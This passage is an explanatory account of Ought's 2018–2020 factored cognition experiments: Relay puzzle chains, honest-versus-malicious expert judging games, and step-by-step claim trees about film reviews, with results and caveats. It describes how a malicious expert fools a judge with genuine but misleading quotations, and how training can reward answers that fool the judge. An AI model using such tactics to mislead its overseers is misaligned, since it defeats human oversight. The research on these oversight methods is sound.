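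One player compared the experience to returning to his own project after a break, when missing notes waste time and effort. Sometimes he could follow the work so far and add to it. Other times he opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step, and in a few cases he needed all ten minutes just to read. He made the most progress when somebody had left a definite task. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and he could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

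Writing a primality test is a self-contained task, the kind that factored cognition depends on. But someone still had to work out that the puzzle needed one, which requires some understanding of the whole puzzle. The same player pointed out that debugging often can't be separated in this way, because finding a bug means understanding both the problem and the code.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thinks splitting up problems like this is hopeless in general, passed on a much harsher account he heard from a participant. In this account, the notes were mostly useless, and players spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had thought this outcome plausible before anyone played.

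The story only partly matches the official write-up, though Wentworth thought the two basically agreed. Goldhaber also described confusing documents and players who struggled to get oriented, but he didn't mention a lone solver, and he presented Prize Strings as a case in which players built on each other's work. Players left 36 of the 40 puzzles unsolved, so a lone solver can't have been the usual ending. The story is also second-hand, and Wentworth remembered the turns as five minutes long, though he said he wasn't sure.

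Some of the four successes could still be the work of one strong programmer in ten minutes, in which case they aren't evidence for dividing the work. This can happen in a relay because every player sees the whole puzzle. A worker in a tree who sees only a subquestion can't take over in the same way.

### Why the failures are hard to interpret

Relay drew on more people than the Mosaic sessions, but fewer of them came back. Each person who signed up took about three turns on average, or half an hour of play. Some played much more, but many must have stopped before they learned to work in ways that helped the next player. Ought responded by trying small, stable teams.

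Players varied widely in skill, and Ought acknowledged that some couldn't have solved these puzzles even alone with unlimited time. When a chain that includes such players fails, the ten-minute limit may have nothing to do with it. Somers spent seven to ten hours on Prize Strings but guessed that practised solvers would need less than one, which suggests how large these differences can be. Goldhaber's range of 20 to 90 minutes is also an estimate for one of the players, and Ought did not have a matched group solve the same puzzles alone. Goldhaber concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than one person.

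Even a matched comparison that clearly favored the alternative to chains would have been weaker evidence against trees, because workers in a tree don't have to do the reading that took up so much of the relay players' turns. Whether people can divide such a puzzle into pieces that make sense on their own is a separate question, and Relay left any such division to the players' initiative.

Goldhaber had hoped that if groups found the game easy, Ought could hold contests between teams to develop better strategies. They did not, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of puzzles, the make-up of the teams or the software. By 2020 Ought had stopped working on Relay.

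Project Euler told the players whether their final answer was right, a form of help that isn't normally available in factored cognition. Players in the 41-player chain could therefore tell that they had not finished. A group that made a similar mistake in its reasoning about economic policy or eye surgery would have had no such warning and might well have handed in its answer.

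## Judges choosing between an honest and a malicious expert, 2019

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking participants to produce answers and began asking them to judge answers that others had produced. It called the old approach factored generation and the new one factored evaluation. In factored generation, a participant might have to list all the nouns in a sentence. In factored evaluation, she sees two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and chooses the better one. Both are forms of factored cognition because a participant can split a question that is too big for her and pass the parts to other people.

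### Why Ought switched to judging

One of Ought's four reasons for the change was that experts can often answer a question already. A doctor can give an opinion on eye surgery without a tree of strangers each working on part of the question for 15 minutes, and developers can train a machine learning system on its final outputs without knowing how it reaches them. Ought wanted to use such abilities directly, as long as someone could assess the answers. This gives up part of factored cognition's appeal for alignment. Stuhlmüller had hoped for systems that work only in small steps that people endorse, but an expert whose answer wins a comparison may have reached it by any method.

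Checking an answer is also often easier than finding it. Ought's example is a Sudoku, which can take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. How much easier it is depends on the question. A completed Sudoku contains everything a checker needs, but to check a one-sentence verdict on eye surgery, a judge may have to go through much of the same evidence as the expert.

The size of the decomposition trees also pushed Ought toward experiments with judges. The remedy it had considered used all-knowing oracles and an adversary who looked for places where decomposition failed, so it already included most of the roles needed for a judging game.

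The remaining reason concerns training. Factored generation produces demonstrations, which are examples of good answers for a model to copy. If the model can't copy them exactly, its developers need a way to determine which of its imperfect attempts is best, and demonstrations alone don't provide one. Suppose a tree of workers lists the drawbacks of eye surgery as "cost and risk of complications". One model produces "price and possible side effects", and another produces "cost and risk of fraud". The second answer shares more words with the demonstration, but the first is better. A judge can identify the better answer by comparing the two directly.

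### The judge's choice as a reward

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a revised version of Stuhlmüller's 2019 talk, defines factored evaluation through his example of laser eye surgery. One expert recommends the surgery and another advises against it. The person asking can't tell which expert is right, but she can judge answers to some much smaller questions. Suppose she asks which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss. One expert replies "appearance, cost, risk of complications" and another "fraud, cancer risk". She can read the posts and reward the reply that fits them better.

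Other questions fall between these extremes, such as which factors she should consider. She needs to learn which factors come up in the Reddit posts and the most recent clinical trial before she can judge answers to this question. She can then ask how surgery and glasses compare on those factors, and what decision follows. With those answers she can choose between the two original experts. Factored evaluation means judging answers to a hard question by asking easier subquestions, and judging the answers to those in the same way, until the answers are simple enough to judge directly.

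Ought called this effectively the same as amplification with reinforcement learning for the distillation step. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, making outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The model proposes its own answers, and a person working with copies of the model scores them instead of producing answers for the model to learn to copy.

William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, wrote this out formally. The author is William Saunders, who joined Ought as a research intern that May. Let M1 be the current model, M2 a system that can consult many copies of M1, and Y a question. M1 proposes an answer X. M2 then scores it, and training adjusts the model in the direction

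M2("How good is answer X to Y?") × ∇ log p_M(X),

where p_M(X) is the probability that the model gives the answer X. The second factor is the change to the model's parameters that makes X more likely, and the score sets the size of the change. Over many attempts, high-scoring answers become more common at the expense of low-scoring ones. In Ought's experiments, the two experts' answers represent two attempts by a model, and the judge's choice between them is the reward.

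Saunders argued that with unlimited computation, imitation and reinforcement learning would both arrive at the answer that M2 rates highest. Shah replied that Saunders's imitation procedure, in which the overseer searches through possible answers for the best one, was a kind of reinforcement learning. In practice, imitation tends to stay close to what people have demonstrated, while reinforcement learning can find better answers than anyone demonstrated but can also drift far from human behaviour.

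Wei Dai, a regular commenter on Christiano's proposals, pointed out that if some bad answers can fool M2, a long enough training run will eventually produce one, reward it, and make it more common. Saunders agreed and thought imitation had the same problem. He hoped M2 could put more effort into each new answer as training went on, or could reject many good answers to keep out the bad ones, but said both ideas still had to be worked out.

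Training favours whatever answers the judge picks, so a model can end up giving answers that fool the judge without any wish to deceive. The malicious expert in Ought's experiments can be seen as a human substitute for this process. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) addresses the same problem with peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other models' answers. The paper proves that honest and informative answers are the best policy once training has settled. Ought had no such proof for its scheme and looked for evidence by having people play it as a game.

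### The rules of the game

Stuhlmüller said it took roughly six months to arrive at this set-up. Ought wanted to reproduce the gap between someone who asks a question and experts who know far more, so it controlled who could read a text. The judge had to answer a question about a text she had never seen, such as what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album. She could read at most 650 characters, or about 115 words, so she could not read the whole review.

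Two experts could read the full review, and each proposed an answer. Ought told the honest expert to be as accurate and helpful as possible. The malicious expert tried to trick the judge into choosing a wrong answer, which had to look plausible to her but be clearly wrong to anyone who read the full text. Without that last condition, both experts could have given defensible readings of an ambiguous review, and nobody could have said which answer was correct.

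Both experts can quote from the text, and neither can fake a quotation or lie about where it appears. Anything else they write may be false. The judge can ask up to six questions before choosing an answer. Each question starts a new game in which a different judge decides which of two expert replies is honest. That judge can also ask questions under the same rules. A branch ends when a judge chooses an answer without asking anything.

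Stuhlmüller demonstrated the game with a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. This table shows three of the questions along one branch. Each letter marks a different judge.

| Judge | Question | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Could Project Habakkuk have worked? | No, the approach had fundamental problems | Yes, if military commanders had not opposed it |
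| B | The television show MythBusters built a boat out of pykrete. How strong an argument is that? | It is a strong argument | Some claims refute it |
| C | Is it true that the MythBusters team didn't think pykrete would work at scale? | A quotation about pykrete being bulletproof | A quotation saying that they built a small boat but doubted an aircraft carrier was possible |

Judge C can easily see that the second quotation answers the question and the first doesn't, even if she knows nothing about ships or the war. Judge B also asks whether the team's doubts, if real, would refute the argument. B is told that the doubts are real and would refute it, and concludes that the argument is weak. Judge A can then give it little weight and look at any other arguments for the plan.

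Both of C's quotations are genuine, so a malicious expert can mislead her by quoting a real passage about something else. The ban on fake quotations protects her only because the honest expert can find a better passage that is short enough to quote.

The experiment fails if the first judge chooses the malicious expert's answer. She can do this even when she reasons correctly, if she relies on a reply that a lower judge should have rejected. A lower judge's mistake doesn't make the experiment fail if it doesn't affect the final choice.

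Ought wanted judges to choose the honest answer consistently, even when the malicious expert was very strong, so a good average would not be enough. As Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter, the scheme would have to withstand every malicious strategy, and human players may not find the best ones. Ought partly made up for this by giving malicious experts many advantages that honest experts did not have. These advantages make a win for the honest expert more impressive but a loss harder to interpret, since the loss may be due to an advantage that no real expert would have.

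Malicious experts earned a reward for tricking the judge, while honest experts earned nothing for winning. When the talk's moderator asked whether honest experts were rewarded, Stuhlmüller said that they should be in the long run, but that for the time being Ought relied on participants to do the right thing. The games could therefore show whether judges recognise an honest answer when they get one, but not whether the prospect of a judge's reward would make a self-interested expert honest, which was the problem the talk had started from.

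### No reliable result by October

Ought reported that by October 2019 more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on its experiments, which is more than volunteers had spent on Mosaic and Relay combined in the whole autumn of 2018. But it said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably on reading questions. It gave no figures for how often each expert won, so the judges may have been anywhere from barely better than chance to close to reliable.

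Even skilled, well-trained participants misread questions or passages and gave or chose wrong answers by accident. A malicious expert could then win without finding any weakness in the method. Ought began to look into ensembling, in which several people do the same subtask and vote on the answer. This helps with accidental mistakes, which different people are likely to make in different places, but not with a misleading quotation that fools most of the voters. It also multiplies the work, and Ought was already struggling to finish its trees.

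Some of the difficulty may have come from the reading questions. Ought wrote in 2022 that, in its early factored cognition experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, it was hard to know whether the idea didn't work or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. Ought described its findings as brittle and highly dependent on assumptions about the task.

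### A tree that was still unfinished after two months

Ought had moved to judging partly to avoid enormous trees, but the new trees also grew large. In what Ought called an extreme example, 22 participants worked on one tree for over two months without answering the top question. They asked 42 subquestions and completed or took on 195 assignments, each a piece of work for one person.

A tree with 42 subquestions could be just two levels deep, though Ought did not describe the actual tree's shape. If the first judge asks all six of her questions, and each of the six judges below her does the same, they ask 6 + 36 = 42 in total. A third full level would add another 216 subquestions.

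Each question needs an honest answer, a malicious answer and a judge. If these are separate assignments, the top question and its 42 subquestions account for 129 of the 195, and much of the rest may be judges returning to their questions after receiving replies. Even at half an hour each, the 195 assignments would take less than 100 hours, which the participants together could have supplied within a week. Most of the two months was therefore probably spent waiting, because a judge who has asked a subquestion can do little until another judge has decided it, and that judge may also be waiting for a reply.

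The 22 participants took an average of nine assignments each. Anyone who judged several questions in the same tree could learn more about the text than 650 characters would tell them, and the game depends on judges not knowing the text. Repeat assignments don't matter for experts, who can read the whole text.

An unfinished tree doesn't show whether the judge would have chosen correctly. So that trees would finish, Ought introduced a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and malicious experts agree to contest just one path down the tree, and on every other question one of them lets the other's answer stand. On a path three levels deep, new judges decide only three subquestions, compared with 258 in a full tree of that depth. Shah likened the idea to debate, an earlier proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

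The shortcut saves a great deal of work but makes the honest expert's job harder, because she has to know which question will decide the outcome and be able to win it. In the Habakkuk game, she could let the malicious expert say that military commanders opposed the plan, since their opposition doesn't show that the ship would have worked, but she had to contest the claim about MythBusters if the judge would base the decision on it. If the malicious expert makes two false claims, and either would be enough to mislead the judge, the honest expert has to contest both.

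Choosing a path is easiest when one failed step refutes the whole argument. Many judgements about a text depend instead on several weak pieces of evidence taken together. For example, a reviewer can show her disappointment with an album through a dozen lukewarm phrases, none of which proves anything alone. An honest expert who may defend only one of those phrases loses most of the evidence.

The two experts also have to agree on the path, although they want opposite outcomes. The malicious expert has an incentive to avoid the question on which the false answer is weakest. Ought doesn't explain in its short description how the experts reach agreement. As with the oracles in Mosaic, a bad choice of branch can mean that nobody examines the point where the method would have failed.

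### Strategies for the judge

The rules don't specify what a judge should ask. Ought expected players to work this out by trying to win and learning from the results. By October, players had found some interesting tactics, and Ought listed four strategies that it or its participants had devised.

Erol Can Akbaba's Claim Validation divides each answer into separate claims. The experts give evidence for every claim and argue about whose evidence is better. Suppose both experts answer that a reviewer likes the singing on an album, but one adds that she finds the record too long and the other that she enjoys its length. The judge can ignore the singing and ask for quotations about the length. This works well when a quotation can settle the difference between two answers. When the answers differ in emphasis, the judge may find most of the claims on both sides true and still not know which answer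 is better.

In Malicious Credences, by Liam Donovan, the judge asks both experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of each answer might mislead her. She also asks for the evidence that would most help her update her beliefs. The honest expert can use these questions to warn her about a trap. But the malicious expert can give false probabilities and warn her about sound parts of the honest answer, so she still has to work out whose warning to believe.

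Christiano and Saunders proposed that the judge always ask what procedure she should use to decide between the two answers, and then carry it out. This resembles the pattern that Stuhlmüller had considered most important in 2018, in which a worker asks how to approach a problem before trying to solve it. The judge does not have to invent a method, but the malicious expert can recommend a bad procedure. Another judge then has to compare two procedures. If she follows the same strategy, she asks for a procedure for comparing them, and this continues until a judge has to recognise a good procedure without help.

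The fourth strategy had two names, Saunders's Factored Justification and Mati Roy's Factored Explanation. The experts start by writing a complete argument for each answer, in a standard format with main and supporting points, and judges then check the two arguments. Nobody has to think of good questions during the game, and the amount of checking is known in advance, but the experts have to foresee what a judge will doubt.

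Ought thought that none of these strategies was sufficient alone, though each could be a starting point for a better one. It concluded that play was not the most effective way to develop strategies, because many of the participants' ideas were too specific to the game's rules or to Pitchfork reviews. For example, a player might notice that reviewers often put their verdict in the last paragraph, and win games by asking for that paragraph, but this wouldn't help anyone judge advice on a subject like eye surgery.

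Ought's staff and the participants also struggled to find good strategies. Ought came to think that a few people would have to work on the problem intensively, and that they would benefit from a background in probability and logic. The 60 or so participants averaged only two or three hours a week. Slow trees probably made the search harder too, since a player whose game took weeks to finish had to wait that long to learn whether her questions were any good.

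Shah took the difficulty as a sign that people who supervise AI systems would need training. He saw clear progress since Ought's previous update, but thought the experiments were still too exploratory to support big conclusions. The failure to find good strategies within a few months weakens the hope that ordinary judges would discover them just by being rewarded for right answers, though it doesn't show that none exist.

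In his talk, Stuhlmüller had hoped for fairly conclusive evidence on limited sets of questions within about a year. By October, Ought had scaled down its plans. Its staff would devise the strategies, and participants would test how well people could carry them out, starting with single-layer trees. Factored Justification suited this plan because it fixes the whole argument before judging starts. In the experiment that Ought (2020) described next, experts prepared short arguments about film reviews, and each judge assessed one step at a time.

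## Arguments about film reviews judged one step at a time, 2020

William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* in January 2020. The experiment used the design of Saunders's Factored Justification, except that each judge saw only one step of the argument. Judges asked no subquestions, so nobody had to wait for a reply, and nearly every argument received a verdict. Ought could then count, for the first time, how often judges who each saw only part of an argument reached the right conclusion about it.

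### Claims, subclaims and quotations

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert and other critics who wrote for his website. An expert read a whole review, chosen at random, and made a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." She had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and Ought treated her opinion as the right answer. She then argued for the claim in either case. When the claim was false, she played the role of the malicious expert in the 2019 games.

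Each argument was a claim tree, with the main claim at the top, subclaims that support it, and quotations from the review that support the subclaims. A tree for the claim about gender might have subclaims about how the review describes the heroine's marriage and her job. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals, which were further quotations meant to undermine a step, for instance by showing that a supporting phrase meant something else in context. The second expert could only quote the review, not explain why a quotation mattered.

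Ought prepared three versions of each tree. The depth-0 version contained only the main claim. The depth-1 version added quotations for and against the claim, which a judge assessed in a single step. The depth-2 version added subclaims between the main claim and the quotations, and it had two kinds of step. Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. The depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average, or roughly three subclaims and one final step.

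The judge of the final step assumed the subclaims were true, so she could properly give 95 per cent to an argument whose subclaims were all invented. The judges further down were responsible for catching invented subclaims, but they didn't know what the subclaims were for.

At depth 1, judges saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations (about 35 words) and up to 200 characters of rebuttal. Reviews could run to 5,000 characters, and a judge saw at most 8 per cent of one that long. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads the whole exchange before deciding.

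### From several judges' numbers to one verdict

At least four people judged each step, and each person gave a probability from 0 to 100 per cent. Ought used a rule with two settings to turn these probabilities into a yes or a no.

The ensembling percentile determines which number represents the group. Suppose four judges give a step 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. To find the 25th percentile, one goes a quarter of the way up the list. There are three gaps between the four numbers, and a quarter of three is 0.75, so the result lies three-quarters of the way from 10 to 20:

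10 + 0.75 × (20 − 10) = 17.5.

A low percentile gives most of the influence to the sceptics in the group, and the 50th percentile is the median. The group's result has to exceed the threshold, so this step fails with a threshold of 50 but passes with a threshold of 15.

The choice of settings can reverse the verdict on a step. In an invented example, four judges give step X 40, 60, 80 and 90 per cent, and four judges give step Y 20, 70, 85 and 95 per cent. The table applies three pairs of settings that Ought compared to these steps.

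| Percentile and threshold | Step X | Step Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, threshold 29 | 40.6, passes | 21.5, fails |
| 25th percentile, threshold 50 | 55, passes | 57.5, passes |
| 50th percentile, threshold 75 | 70, fails | 77.5, passes |

Most of Y's judges are more confident than X's, but one of Y's judges has strong doubts. When the 1st percentile is used, her doubts alone are enough to reject Y, whether she has noticed something important or misread the question.

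Ought combined the steps with a weakest-link rule, which accepts the main claim only if every step passes. If judges pass each sound step 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other steps, an argument with four sound steps passes only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Unnecessary subclaims also count, so an expert whose argument is already sufficient can have it rejected because she added a subclaim that fails.

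The rule can also accept weak arguments. If the group gives each of four steps a 60 per cent chance of holding, the argument passes a threshold of 50 per cent. But if those numbers are right and the steps are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 13 per cent.

### What the judges got right

Ought built 51 claim trees for 51 reviews and collected 2,722 judgements: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. Two trees had too few judgements for some of their steps, so Ought analysed only the other 49. The main claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25.

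The depth-0 judgements test whether people could guess the answers without evidence, as test takers can on some SAT questions. They could not, since the median probability was 50 per cent for both true and false claims. When Ought asked people simply to say true or false, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

Ought measured the verdicts' precision (the share of accepted claims that are true), recall (the share of true claims that the judges accept) and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that are correct). It cared most about precision because, if verdicts like these were used as a reward for training an AI system, accepting a false claim would reward the system for a misleading argument, whereas rejecting a true claim would only waste a good argument. For each depth, Ought therefore looked for the settings that gave the highest recall while keeping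 precision above 80 per cent.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59 | 30th, 69 | 1st, 23 |
| True claims accepted | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

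The totals show that Ought left out the two incomplete trees only at depth 2, although it said that the whole analysis covered 49.

At depth 2, the judges got 34 verdicts right, an accuracy of 0.69. This is less impressive given that a rule that rejects every claim would get 25 right, an accuracy of 0.51. The judges rejected most of the false claims, but also more than half of the true ones.

Still, ten of the eleven claims they accepted at depth 2 were true, as were nine of the eleven at depth 1. If acceptance had nothing to do with truth, results at least this good would occur about once in 560 tries at depth 2 and about once in 60 at depth 1. These odds would be strong evidence if Ought had fixed its settings in advance.

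### How much depends on the settings

Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth. It had picked a threshold beforehand based on earlier work, but the experiment had changed so much since then that it no longer considered the comparison helpful. A search through many combinations will usually find one that happens to fit the data. In the depth-0 column, where people had no evidence and could only guess, the search still produced perfect precision and an accuracy of 0.55.

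For the depth-2 judgements, the 1st percentile and a threshold of 29 give an accuracy of 0.67 and a precision of 0.90, but other settings give much worse results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, accuracy drops to 0.59 and precision to 0.60, and with the median and a threshold of 75, accuracy is only 0.55. Switching from the first pair of settings to the second adds three true claims to those accepted, but also about seven false ones. Anyone who had chosen the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 in advance, a natural choice, would have concluded that the method barely works. Ought mapped accuracy and precision over the whole range of settings and found that good combinations were rare.

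One result depends less on this search. Ought took the 25th percentile for every step and looked at the weakest step in each tree. Nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25 per cent, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. The judges were therefore finding real faults in some of the false arguments without seeing the review or the rest of the argument.

But most of the false arguments had no step that looked this weak. A rule that rejected only the ten trees with such a step would get 32 of 49 verdicts right, nearly as many as Ought's best setting, but it would also accept 16 of the 25 false claims. Ought gave precision priority because two rules with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in how well they protect someone from a misleading expert.

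### Disagreement among judges

Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, even though they saw the same few lines of evidence. Ought had expected ensembling to smooth out occasional mistakes, and it took the disagreement as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough to participants.

Judges asked "how likely" a claim is can interpret the question differently. One may answer 50 per cent because the evidence is balanced, and another because she thinks there isn't enough evidence to say. A third might give 10 per cent to a claim that the quotations merely fail to support, reasoning that an expert with a good quotation would have used it. All three could have understood the quotations equally well. A vote among such judges therefore combines different interpretations of the question as well as different readings of the text. Ought suggested starting again with something simpler, such as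 arguments about arithmetic.

Judges rated true claims higher than false ones, but they also tended to believe what they read. The average rating for most steps was above 50 per cent, even when the expert who wrote the claim had meant it to be false. Some true claims persuaded nearly everybody, but judges did not reject any false claim as widely.

People seem to have become more inclined to believe even false claims once they had seen quotations selected to support them, despite the rebuttals alongside. They weren't simply in the habit of trusting claims, because without evidence the median was exactly 50 per cent. The comparison is rough, since at depth 0 people judged only main claims and at depth 2 most steps concerned subclaims. But it fits what the experts had set out to do. A person who reads 35 words chosen by an advocate sees only what the advocate selected, and a clever selection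 from 5,000 characters can support many false claims.

It also helps explain why the best setting at depth 2 used the 1st percentile. If most judges lean towards belief, the average is not very informative, and the most useful information comes from the one person who objects. Ought noted that using the mean would have let more false claims through. With seven or eight judgements per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest number anybody gave. A depth-2 tree collected about 32 judgements, and a single low one was usually enough to reject the tree.

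This is quite different from the voting that Ought had planned in 2019. Under a veto, one judge's mistake decides the outcome, and the risk grows with the number of judges. If one judge in ten gives a very low number by mistake, a sound step escapes such a mistake 66 per cent of the time with four judges, but only 28 per cent of the time with twelve.

Ought had at least four judges assess each step and collected more judgments where it could, partly to give participants a steady supply of work. A step could therefore fail where an equally strong one passed, simply because more people had judged it. This is awkward for a method whose reliability is supposed to come from combining many people's work, since asking more people could make a sound argument less likely to pass.

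Judges were also not completely isolated, because Ought had a limited pool of participants and many of them judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to assign them to different trees, asked whether they recognised the argument, and discarded their judgements if they did. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. These precautions are better than any in the Mosaic sessions, although they rely on people noticing and admitting what they remember.

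### Why judges accepted false claims

Judges had to explain each judgement in writing. Ought reviewed the wrong verdicts tree by tree for the setting with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50. It counted nine false claims that the judges had accepted, although its own precision and recall figures imply eight. In eight of the nine trees, judges hadn't noticed that the evidence left part of a claim unsupported. The individual steps were too complicated in eight trees, and seven trees had both problems.

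In three of the nine trees, the evidence was also ambiguous or figurative, and such quotations can be convincing out of context. In a simplified example, the false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert supported it with two phrases from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A reader who sees only these phrases has good reason to think the activists are teenagers, but the reviewer was describing adults in their twenties as immature.

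Ought put the difficulty in terms of probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quotation, and t the full review. Then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

Someone who has seen only the quotation would judge the claim more likely true than not, while someone who has read the whole review would judge it very unlikely. The rebuttal has to close that gap in 200 characters. Sometimes a 300-character quotation would have been enough, but in other cases the information needed to correct the first impression was spread over the whole review.

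The second expert could quote the review's description of one activist as a former aid worker who trained at Stanford, which fits easily into 200 characters. That description shows that one member is an adult, but not that the others are, so a judge could still imagine an adult in charge of a group of schoolchildren. The rules didn't allow someone who had read the review to settle the matter with one sentence explaining that the members are adults and that "kids" is an insult.

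Missing evidence is harder still to rebut with quotations. In another tree, the main claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. It had four subclaims, again in simplified form:

1. The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about how to interpret Chinese history.
2. The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese Communism.
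3. The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
4. The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The four subclaims do not establish the main claim, though they seem to, and the judges missed this. A person can be excited that a film is spreading, and know that it is political, without being excited that its politics are spreading. None of the subclaims identifies what the reviewer was glad about, which Ought's expert knew was the film's artistic treatment of history.

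Ought didn't name the film, but the description fits Ebert's 1994 review of *To Live*, Zhang Yimou's story of a Chinese family from the 1940s to the Cultural Revolution. Ebert reported that the Chinese authorities had forbidden the director even to speak about the film. He found it exciting to see such films emerge from China and called them "history being written, celebrated, and mourned". He wrote that Zhang "stands apart from all the political currents". If this is the right review, that phrase may be the best rebuttal available, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a director can stand apart from political movements and still make a political statement that a critic is glad to see.

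The second expert couldn't point to the fault by quoting the review, because a quotation can only show what is in the text, and the fault was that something was missing from the argument. The review had no passage such as "I am not glad about the politics" to quote. Judges had to notice the gap on their own by comparing the exact wording of the main claim with four statements that all sound relevant.

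Ought's main proposal was to let the second expert make claims as well as quote. Each rebuttal could then have its own supporting quotations and a further rebuttal against it. This would help a great deal with the Chinese film, because the second expert could write, "None of these subclaims says what the reviewer was glad about." The judge could immediately check that claim against the four lines already in front of her, without having to trust the expert.

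The same remedy would require more checking in the case of the activists. "The members are adults" is a statement about a review that the judge can't read, and a dishonest expert could just as easily write the opposite, so other judges would have to check it against further quotations. The ban on explanations had kept the rebutting expert honest and the trees small. Lifting it would make arguments easier to correct but also longer.

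Ought also wanted to make individual steps simpler. The step about the Chinese film could be split by asking separately what the reviewer was excited about. But somebody first has to suspect that the argument goes wrong there, as with the contradictory replies about gold in *Silas Marner*.

### Why judges rejected true claims

At the same setting, judges rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. Ought attributed eight of these errors at least partly to the experts who had built the trees, because they had chosen quotations that didn't clearly support a subclaim, worded a claim vaguely, or made a subclaim more specific than necessary.

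Judges who rejected a true claim may have judged correctly. They were asked whether the evidence supported the claim, so if an expert had backed a true claim with poor evidence, they were right to reject the step. Ought counted this as an error because it compared the verdict with the truth of the claim, not the quality of the argument. The low recall therefore reflects the experts' skill as well as the judges'. How often judges accepted false claims is a better measure of their skill, because an argument for a claim that really is false must have a fault somewhere.

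Ought later decided that the main claim wasn't necessarily false in three of the nine trees with accepted false claims, and that its truth was ambiguous in five of the twelve trees with rejected true claims. So in 8 of the 21 errors, Ought had doubts about whether the claim had been labelled correctly, even though the expert had been at least 90 per cent sure. It proposed that several people review each main claim before anyone built a tree for it. This probably wouldn't improve the method, but the experiment would measure it more fairly.

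Six of the rejected true claims had a different problem, in that their support in the review was indirect or ambiguous. Better experts might not have solved this. A critic can show that a film is original by describing its scenes for two paragraphs, without calling it original. Ought gave the example of a paragraph about a woman called Ruth who puts up with one indignity after another. An elderly person at the nursing home where she works is racist, a pickup truck blows black smoke in a traffic jam, and a stranger in a bar gives away the plot of the book she is reading. Each sentence alone gives little evidence of whether the film is good, but the paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable.

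The critic's paragraph has about 750 characters, nearly four times as many as an expert could quote in one step. If she quotes the incident in the bar, the judge learns what happens in the film but nothing about its quality. She could divide the paragraph among several subclaims, but each judge would still see only one incident and would rightly say that it doesn't show much. The critic conveys approval through the detail and sympathy of the whole account, which nobody reads in full at any step of the method.

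The example may make the problem look slightly worse than it was, because the same review says elsewhere that the film is worth seeing. An expert arguing that the critic liked the film could have quoted that. But not every review includes such a clear statement, and without one, an honest expert faces the same difficulty that an honest expert in 2019 would have had with a dozen lukewarm phrases about an album.

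Ought expected larger trees to help, since they would leave room to discuss such nuances. An expert could add subclaims about the critic's tone or about what the incidents have in common. But each addition would create another step that judges might reject. Under the weakest-link rule, an argument built on a dozen hints that are weak alone but persuasive together could fail at any one of them, unless the expert finds a way to present them all in one step.

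### One level or two

The improvement from depth 0 to depth 1 is the largest in the experiment, but it isn't evidence for factored cognition. A depth-1 judge sees the entire short argument, while a depth-0 judge sees only the claim. Only the depth-2 trees divided an argument among people who couldn't see one another's parts, so the relevant comparison is between depth 1 and depth 2.

At depth 2, judges evaluated 49 trees and accepted ten true claims and one false one. At depth 1, they evaluated the same 49 plus two more, one with a true main claim and one with a false one, and accepted nine true claims and two false ones. On the 49 shared trees, depth 2 produced 34 correct verdicts and depth 1 produced between 31 and 33, depending on how its judges ruled on the two extra trees. The 0.04 difference in accuracy therefore amounts to one to three film reviews, and Ought said that its results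 don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

Several features of the experiment favoured depth 2. Ought told the experts to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. At depth 2, judges of the final step could read up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttal, while depth-1 judges had 400 characters in total. Some of the extra text, however, was standard wording that added no information. Each subclaim had its own quotations, so a depth-2 tree could also use more of the review. It also received about 32 judgements, compared with seven at depth 1. If depth 2 had clearly won, it would have been hard to tell whether the extra level, the extra text or the extra people had made the difference.

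However, a depth-2 argument had to pass about four steps instead of one, and its experts had to word several subclaims well. These difficulties could have hidden a real benefit from splitting. At best, arguments divided among isolated judges did about as well as shorter arguments that one judge could see whole, and even that result depends on settings that Ought fitted to each depth separately.

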